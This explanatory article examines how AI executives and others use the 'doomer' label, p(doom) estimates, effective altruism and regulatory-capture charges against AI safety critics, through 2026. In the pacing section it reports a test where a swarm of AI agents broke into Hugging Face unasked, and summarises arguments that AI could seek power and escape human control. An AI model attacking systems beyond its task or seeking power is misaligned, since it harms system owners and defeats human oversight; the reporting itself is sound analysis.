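# How AI executives use the "doomer" label and question who funds their critics

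## What does it mean to call someone an AI doomer?

"AI doomer" is a mostly pejorative name for someone who thinks artificial intelligence is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Few of the people it describes chose it for themselves. AI executives, technology investors, political groups and US government officials have all used it against critics of the industry. People who use the label often also accuse these critics of wanting regulation for their own gain and of speaking for their funders.

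People with different views and roles get called AI doomers. Some want companies to stop building more powerful AI. Others want those companies to publish their safety plans and would then be content for the work to continue. A few run AI companies themselves.

### Existential risk and p(doom)

The doomer's belief concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A world in which people survived but could never again overrule their machines would fit this definition. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not fit the definition because humanity could recover from it.

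People who worry about AI say that developers are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, without yet knowing how to make sure it would follow human instructions and respect human values. They fear that if developers build it before they know how, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity.

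People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), the probability they assign to catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. It was used mainly by insiders until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. In a survey that year, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%, so a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the average. A researcher could answer 5% and still deny that the danger is imminent, so the survey doesn't necessarily contradict the Inquirer's account of expert opinion.

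Individual estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the figure below 0.01%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said 10 to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says more than 95%.

Comparing these numbers is risky because people give them in answer to different questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for the next decade alone. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50%, but only if someone builds superintelligence. Suppose a person agrees with Irving, sees a 40% chance that anyone builds it, and sees no danger otherwise. That person's overall p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Two people who share all these views could therefore quote 50% and 20%, depending on which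 question each is answering.

### How the word reached AI

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about what would happen when the oil ran out. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". The word then spread through arguments about climate change, helped by a 2019 essay in which the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that it was too late to avert catastrophe. By then "doomer" usually meant someone who had given up.

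The word kept that sense when people began applying it to AI in about 2023, but it fits badly. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer from a volunteer-supported project that shares the concern, distinguishes three beliefs that can get someone called a doomer: that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, that it is highly probable but still worth fighting, and that it is inevitable and not worth resisting. Only the third matches the older meaning, and the explainer describes it as uncommon. Even Yudkowsky, who is at the pessimistic extreme, campaigns for governments to act. Many AI researchers hold the mildest belief, as do the heads of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable systems.

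AISafety.info also points out that the word mixes up how likely someone thinks a disaster is with what that person wants done about it. Amodei accepts a risk of up to 25% and runs a frontier lab, while someone who puts the risk at 3% might want a ban because they think even that is an outrageous chance to take with everyone's life. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed separate terms for the two questions. His terms for the first, none of which has caught on, are "AGI-wary" for a p(doom) of around 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80% and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.)

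Speakers who use "doomer" as a criticism may not have a probability in mind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used it to describe a temperament, saying doomers have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" (Fortune, 2026). By September 2026 the word was also being applied to a warning from a former Anthropic researcher. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

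### People who want a halt and people who want rules

Halt advocates want to stop or ban the development of more powerful AI, at least until someone can show that it is safe. They include the protest groups PauseAI and StopAI, as well as MIRI, which argues for an international halt. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, though not AI in general. It pays popular YouTube creators to cover the subject.

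Reform-oriented critics want the labs regulated, more transparent or better governed, but do not ask them to stop. Encode, for example, describes itself as "pro-human pro-AI" and lists an Illinois AI safety act among its recent wins. It had three full-time employees in October 2025, when *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported Encode's accusation that OpenAI had used intimidation to undermine the California law. The Midas Project, a watchdog, monitors technology companies and publicises what it regards as corner-cutting.

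The two camps share some of the same fears but disagree about the remedy. Encode's mission statement mentions the possibility that AI could "entirely escape human control", a concern ControlAI shares. Under a transparency law, a lab could still train its next model after making the required disclosures, but under a halt it could not.

The "doomer" label obscures the difference between wanting to regulate AI and wanting to shut its development down. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* used the word for StopAI after one of the group's cofounders renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, has used a wider version, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) described as an alleged network of billionaires behind public distrust of AI. Sacks applies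 the phrase to organisations that push for tougher regulation. That usage puts Encode, which works to get such laws passed, in the same category as StopAI, which wants AI development shut down.

Industry-backed super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) also call the whole AI safety community "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The newsletter Obsolete described two accounts on X, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", that posed as opponents of each other. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project had connected both accounts to a single advocacy group, the sister organisation of one of these super PACs.

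When "doomer" refers both to people who want a ban and to people who want disclosure laws, a speaker can blame each group for what the other does. The speaker can cite a threat by one StopAI member as a reason to distrust a disclosure bill, or cite Encode's lobbying as evidence that people who want a ban secretly want friendly regulation.

### Why effective altruism comes up

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good by using reasoning and evidence. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. AI safety became a major cause later, especially among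 "longtermists", who give great weight to protecting future generations. EA comes up in arguments about doomers partly because donors connected with it have supported much AI safety work, and many of its adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is also easy to attack, because its best-known champion, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, damaged its reputation when he was convicted of fraud. Trump administration officials began attacking the movement openly in September 2026. Having ties to EA does not make someone a member, though. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist, although the company had early links to people who do.

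### Regulatory capture, Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it ought to restrain, for instance by shutting out their competitors. A large company may welcome a licence that costs ten million dollars a year, because it can afford the fee and a start-up cannot.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules come about. He had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. He concluded that firms want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide that protection while the public believes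 the rule serves only the common good.

Yandle's example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle argued that deals of this sort succeed best where there is a broad public concern whose "solution" happens to move money from one group to another. In 1999, he wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars had applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

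The bootleggers and Baptists need not conspire or even speak to each other, and the Baptists are sincere. The model does not settle whether Sunday drinking is harmful, because a bootlegger's profit is not evidence either way.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the model to AI in June 2023, in a section of his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). He regarded fear of AI as a moral panic. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised his Baptists as the panic's missionaries and his bootleggers as those who take advantage of it, which is close to Yandle's model. But Andreessen also said the Baptists' position was so unscientific and extreme that he would "question their motives as well". His version loses the most useful part of the model, because if the Baptists are suspect too, it has no one who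 could be sincerely worried.

The scheme can also be applied to Andreessen himself. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures TIME took from The Information. An investor with that portfolio stands to gain from light regulation, much as a bootlegger gains when bars are closed. A possible financial motive doesn't make Andreessen, or the people he was writing about, wrong about AI.

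### Three kinds of attack

The attacks on AI's critics come in three kinds: the label, the motive charge and the funding charge. Each needs its own evidence.

For the label "doomer" to be true, the accuser has to say which belief it refers to, and the critic has to hold that belief. If it means someone who thinks catastrophe is plausible enough to guard against, it accurately describes a great many people and is hardly an insult. If it means a fatalist, it is false of nearly everyone who campaigns, since fatalists have no reason to lobby. "Cultist" is a claim about how a group behaves. Supporting it would take evidence such as members deferring to a leader, or the group punishing doubt and keeping its conclusion whatever happens. A high p(doom), meaning a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe, doesn't show any of this. Even a fair label wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because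 a gloomy person can be right about the odds.

The motive charge is the claim that someone warns for gain rather than from belief. Sacks made it in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as TechCrunch reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the version people raised when Coxon resigned: public worry leads to regulation, the frontier labs shape it, and experimenting with new models becomes too expensive for anyone else. The charge is true only if the proposed rule would leave the speaker better off than no rule, and if that gain explains the warning. The first condition can be checked against the text of a bill, by asking who must comply and at what cost. The second is much harder to establish. Support for the rule doesn't prove it, since Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers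 support the same rule for different reasons. It helps to know whether the speaker gave the same warning before having anything to gain, and whether the speaker also backs rules that would hurt their own interests.

The charge that doomers are motivated by profit needs a different explanation when it is aimed at people who want AI development halted, because a ban would close the market that the labs supposedly want to corner. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* offers one, arguing that the worst doomers are those who make their living from the panic itself. Its two examples are Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which works mainly on holding technology companies to account. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the label's suggestion that doomers are cultists who believe too much, since a profiteer need not believe anything. An accuser who says both of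 one person needs to explain how they fit together. The two accusations are easier to make about different people in the same coalition.

The funding charge is the claim, often only hinted at, that a critic speaks for whoever pays them. Ough reports that one researcher argued in September 2026 that the people amplifying Coxon's posts drew on donors who were also investors in Anthropic. OpenAI raised the same suspicion in 2025 when it subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits. The accuser has to show that money reached the critic, that the payer has a stake in the message, and that the money changed what the critic says. Tax filings and grant databases can often settle the first point. The last is harder to show because donors tend to give to people who already agree with them, which looks much the same from the outside as buying an opinion. It depends on what the critic said before the grant,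 the terms attached, and whether the critic has ever opposed the funder's interests.

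## Which AI executives have used the label, and about whom?

Senior people at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used "doomer" or "doomerism" in public since 2023, but with different meanings. At Meta, Yann LeCun used "doomer" for people who wanted strict control of AI. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei used it for people who say AI can never be made safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used "doomerism" for an attitude that OpenAI should avoid. By October 2026, Fortune was using "doomerism" for warnings that Altman and Amodei had given.

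### LeCun at Meta

In Paris in June 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called people who worry about existential risk "preposterous" (Kahn, 2023). The word "doomers" in the headline of that report, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, was Fortune's. By September 5 LeCun was using the word himself, in a post recommending a Fast Company article that covered "my anti-AI-doomer stance" (LeCun, 2023).

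LeCun set out what he thought doomers believed in a post called "The Doomer's Delusion", which Muffett copied onto his blog in *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. Its numbered chain of reasoning starts from "AI is likely to kill us all". In LeCun's account, the doomer concludes that a few companies must monopolise AI under tight regulation, that every system needs a remote kill switch, and that developers must be liable forever for what others do with their models. LeCun's doomer also wants to ban open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Meta gave its Llama models away in roughly this way, so a ban would have done more harm to Meta than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

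Nobody on LeCun's list wants to halt AI development. A halt would also prevent the monopoly. The doomer LeCun describes shares halt advocates' belief about the danger but asks for the rules he thinks a large lab would want.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He said that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. He was questioning the motives of the heads of three of Meta's competitors. All three had certainly helped to spread the fear, though this doesn't show why they did it. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recalls that in May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked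 the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

LeCun also called doomsayers "apocalyptic cults", a remark that The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* connects to messages on PauseAI's chat server. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he compared existential fears in general to an "apocalyptic cult". He and fellow AI researcher François Chollet argued that people who think catastrophe is certain feel helpless and may become anxious or depressed instead of looking for solutions.

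In May 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun made much the same complaint about chief executives. He said their warnings of mass job losses were "extremely destructive" and were making high school students depressed (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*).

### Amodei as target and user

"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in a podcast interview released on July 30, 2025, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He explained that his father had died of a disease whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% over the next three or four years, so he felt he already understood the harm of slow scientific progress. He said that people who cheered for faster AI on social media and called him a doomer had no moral credibility. Fortune (2025) treated the interview as an escalation of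 his feud with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. When Kantrowitz said Huang thought Amodei wanted to control the whole industry, Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

Near the end of the same conversation, he used the word about other people, describing "a cadre of people who are just doomers" and who claim to know that nobody can build AI safely. He said he had looked at their arguments and found them "gobbledygook". He accepted that AI might endanger humanity as a whole, but he did not accept that anyone could prove this was inevitable.

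Amodei defines a doomer unusually narrowly, as someone who is certain that the problem has no solution. Neither Amodei himself nor a person who put the chance of catastrophe at 60% but thought more research might lower it would qualify. Most people who call him a doomer use the word more loosely.

He also told Kantrowitz that if models advanced by a few years while the techniques for controlling them stood still, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". He said he was warning people early so that this would not be necessary.

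Amodei widened the definition in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His first advice on discussing AI's risks was "Avoid doomerism". He used the word to mean believing that doom is inevitable, but also "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A backlash followed, and by 2025 politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities and not its dangers. Amodei doesn't say whose voices he meant, but campaigners for a pause are the most likely candidates, because a pause was the best-known drastic demand of 2023.

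Later in the essay, Amodei set out the argument he thinks many doomers rely on. It holds that developers train an AI on many different tasks, and because gaining power helps with almost all of them, the AI learns to seek power, keeps doing so in the real world, and ends up taking control from humans. Amodei objected that this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. Anthropic's researchers had found that models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. The models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and nobody can deduce from first principles what they will do. This worried him too, because an unpredictable system can turn out to be destructive. He disagreed with the doomers about how sure anyone could be, and about how much governments should do before the evidence improved.

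In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism", meaning that Amodei criticised people who state the danger plainly so that he would look like the sensible middle. Mowshowitz has a point about tone. In the essay Mowshowitz was responding to, Amodei imagined a security official describing advanced AI as perhaps the most serious national security threat ever, and a reader who didn't know Amodei had written that might well call its author a doomer. But Amodei asked for less than the people he was criticising. He wanted limited rules first, and stronger ones only if better evidence of danger appeared.

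Fortune (2026) reported that he was still disputing the charge in August 2026, when he denied in a post on X that he was too negative and pointed to essays that gave AI's benefits as much room as its risks. He said social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was. He agreed that the public had a poor opinion of AI, but blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments.

Anthropic's early links to effective altruism leave Amodei open to similar criticism. When Kantrowitz asked about Sam Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic, Amodei said they had probably met four or five times. Amodei had sold him non-voting shares and kept him off the board because he thought Bankman-Fried sounded like a bad person to deal with every day. That put some distance between Anthropic and Bankman-Fried without breaking with the movement's ideas, and Amodei said Bankman-Fried's enthusiasm for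 AI safety was part of why taking his money had seemed sensible.

### Lehane and the attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. He then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, according to Muir, writing in The New World. Two days later, a man and a woman shot at the house from a car. Authorities said hatred of AI motivated the firebombing, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*. They found a manifesto in which the suspect, who had travelled from Texas, warned that AI would make humanity extinct and threatened murder.

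In a blog post published within hours of the firebombing, Altman first suggested that a journalist's critical investigative article about him had led to it. Mother Jones (2026) called the suggestion unsubstantiated. He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that he and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade supplying that rhetoric. In 2015 Altman had written that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

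Within a week of the firebombing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, talked about doomers in an interview with the San Francisco Standard. Angelo (2026) reported the interview for Fortune on April 17 in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*. Lehane is a political operative who worked in the Clinton White House, fought local housing rules at Airbnb, and then set up the super PAC Fairshake in the cryptocurrency industry (Lapowsky, *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*).

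Lehane said some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He then described two extremes. At one, he said, people expect everyone to live by the beach and paint watercolours while AI does the work. At the other are those he "would call the doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He complained that people kept making extreme predictions that had not come true. He said it was the industry's job to explain why AI would be good for people and their families.

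It isn't clear whom Lehane meant. Angelo opened the article with forecasts of mass unemployment from Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and presented Lehane as asking the industry to tone down its own messages. NonZero Newsletter thought he was connecting the doomers with the attack on Altman's house. The Times of India's *OpenAI Global Affairs Officer Chris Lehane is very angry with everyone* defined doomers as people who think AI threatens humanity with extinction. Lehane's own description mentions neither unemployment nor extinction. It also doesn't seem to fit people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, since they don't usually take a dark view of humans.

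If he did mean people who warn of extinction, some evidence supports him. The suspect's manifesto was about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts on the chat platform Discord and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped a long process of radicalisation. But the suspect could have encountered that talk in many places, and Altman himself had been one source of it since 2015. Not all violence against the industry comes from fear of extinction, either. Shortly before the firebombing, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a local data centre, and left a note there reading "no data centers".

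Angelo thought the data so far supported some of Lehane's scepticism, citing a survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom saw little effect from AI on their operations. The survey is evidence against the forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but it is irrelevant to whether a future system could escape human control.

In the same month, Altman criticized Anthropic by name for withholding its new model, Claude Mythos, from public release. He called this "fear-based marketing" on the journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast, Index.vn reported. He said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that frightening the public was an effective way to justify it. LeCun had made almost the same accusation against Altman in 2023.

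### How the word came back to the lab leaders in September 2026

Altman used the word on September 2, 2026, at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. He told Axios that AI models were becoming superhuman at many things and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He then said, "I don't want to go too doomer here", and added that so far it had all gone quite well. On stage, he called OpenAI's people "the pragmatic centrists", who wanted to avoid both "blind optimism" and doomerism. Both remarks appear in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Lehane had placed OpenAI between the same two extremes in April.

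Six days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His line about "gambling with our lives" got most of the attention, but his argument was more careful. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure on it, not fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

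Coxon became harder to dismiss as an outsider when Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied on X that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

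On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the labs to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. He had described a similar situation to Kantrowitz the year before, in which models advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them.

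He used "pacing" to mean coordinated limits on the speed of frontier AI development, and proposed introducing it in stages. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

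Amodei was careful not to sound like a halt advocate, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A halt advocate could answer that governments need years to negotiate a slowdown, so 2023 was a good time to start.

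Altman endorsed the proposal the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Musk had already signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause.

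Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, pointed out that this came only days after Coxon's resignation. Coxon may have affected the timing, but he probably wasn't the main cause. Neither of Amodei's two reasons involved him. Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and on September 2 he had already told Axios that progress on safety would set the company's speed from then on.

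President Trump responded on September 14 by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and also called it a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Grech wrote that by September 17 neither Altman nor Musk had further defended the position they had endorsed. Nvidia's Huang then told CBS News that the "doomsday narratives" of leaders like Altman and Amodei were "irresponsible", and that these leaders must have ulterior reasons for spreading them.

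*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) quotes Huang and Trump, but none of the quoted remarks contains the word "doomer". Fortune put "AI doomerism" in the headline, as it did with "doomers" in a 2023 headline about LeCun. At the start of September, Altman had used "doomerism" for the mistake that he said OpenAI must not make. By October 4, Fortune was using it for warnings that Huang attributed to Altman. Altman's opinion of the danger had not changed much, given what he wrote in 2015, but he was now asking the industry to slow down, which would cost other people money.

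Some critics of the lab leaders thought the danger was real but objected to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself, particularly at the suggestion of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Altman had supported Amodei's slowdown, but in October he told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly over regulation, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said some people thought AI was so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". This was a milder version of his complaint from April about people who want to keep AI in a few hands. An Anthropic spokesperson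 replied that the rules the company proposed would apply only to the most advanced models.

### Halt advocates, reformers or rivals?

Only some of the executives' statements contain the word "doomer", but the others express the same hostility in different words.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Target | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist, Meta | "preposterous" | People who fear existential risk | Remarks in Paris |
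| September 2023 | LeCun | "my anti-AI-doomer stance" | Nobody in particular | Post sharing an article |
| October 2023 | LeCun | "fear-mongering" | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Dispute over regulation |
| While at Meta | LeCun | "The Doomer's Delusion" | Supporters of strict control | Social media post |
| While at Meta | LeCun | "apocalyptic cults" | Doomsayers, including PauseAI members | Messages on PauseAI's chat server |
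| July 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | "a cadre of people who are just doomers" | People who say AI cannot be made safe | Podcast interview |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "Avoid doomerism" | The "least sensible voices" of 2023–24 | Essay |
| April 2026 | Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer, OpenAI | "the doomers" | People with a "dark view of humanity" | Interview after the firebombing |
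| April 2026 | Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | "fear-based marketing" | Anthropic | Podcast interview |
| September 2026 | Altman | "I don't want to go too doomer here" | Himself | Interview at the G20 summit |
| September 2026 | Altman | "We don't want to fall into doomerism" | An attitude OpenAI should avoid | On stage at the same summit |
| September 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive, Nvidia | "doomsday narratives" | Altman and Amodei | Television interview |

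Of the twelve statements, three are aimed at halt advocates or people close to them (Amodei's two and LeCun's remark about cults), and three at frontier labs or the people who run them. Only "The Doomer's Delusion" is mainly about people who want regulation, though LeCun was describing rules that he thought the big labs wanted. Two of Altman's remarks are about himself or his own company, and the remaining three statements are too general to assign to anyone. No executive in the table attacks a reform-oriented group such as Encode or The Midas Project by name.

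These counts are small and come from five speakers, and LeCun made five of the statements. They aren't enough to establish how often executives at Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI use the word, or what any of these people say in private.

Seven of the statements contain "doomer" or "doomerism", and none of them names a person or an organisation other than the speaker's own. When executives did name an opponent, it was usually a competitor, whom they accused of frightening people for gain. Altman and Amodei could answer such accusations, and Amodei did so at length. It is much harder to answer Lehane, because nobody knows whether he was talking about them.

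## Do "doomer" and "cult" fairly describe people who want AI development halted?

People who apply these words to halt advocates have a serious case, which starts with forecasts that are extreme and hard to check. Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Nobody has yet built the superintelligence these fears are mostly about, so a forecaster can always say the disaster is still coming.

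Earlier alarms were not followed by disaster either. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later. In 2023 Musk and other signatories of an open letter asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the labs went on training.

The fear may also look more widespread than it is because one small circle keeps repeating it. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang described a "sprawling network" of political committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocates. By November 2026, effective altruism faced accusations of "cult-like behavior and alarmism",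 according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

Finally, frightening people does harm. LeCun and Chollet worried about despair, but violence is a more serious risk, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone has an obvious reason to attack it.

### How unusual is the fear?

Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, which suggests that the fear is not a fringe belief. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. In the 2024 round, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Alexander (2026) reports these figures in *AI Safety Is Not A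 Corporate Plot* and adds that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander, a blogger, has a side in this argument, having helped write AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

The "over half" figure is probably only a small rise on the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which Grace's team asked each of 2,778 researchers one of three versions of the question. One version was about "future AI advances" in general, another added a limit of 100 years, and the third was specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of people gave a probability of 10% or more, according to figures IFLScience quoted. The median was 5% on two versions and 10% on the other.

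Some researchers object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that asking people to estimate the chance of extinction promotes the idea that it is a real prospect. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist whom Grace's team had invited, declined to take part. Wording does matter in surveys like this one. When Grace's team asked about the arrival of advanced AI in two ways, the median dates were more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The answers about extinction varied much less across three wordings, though all three mentioned extinction.

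Researchers worried about AI might also have been more likely to reply. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023 and heard from 15% of them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also means that part of the result comes from people who had hardly considered the question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Grace's surveys are good evidence of what AI researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. AI Impacts itself says people should treat the numbers as rough estimates.

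A survey larger than Grace's asked over 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", though AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded that existential risk was not their main worry. This is compatible with Grace's results, since a person can see a 10% chance of eventual extinction and still worry more about misinformation now.

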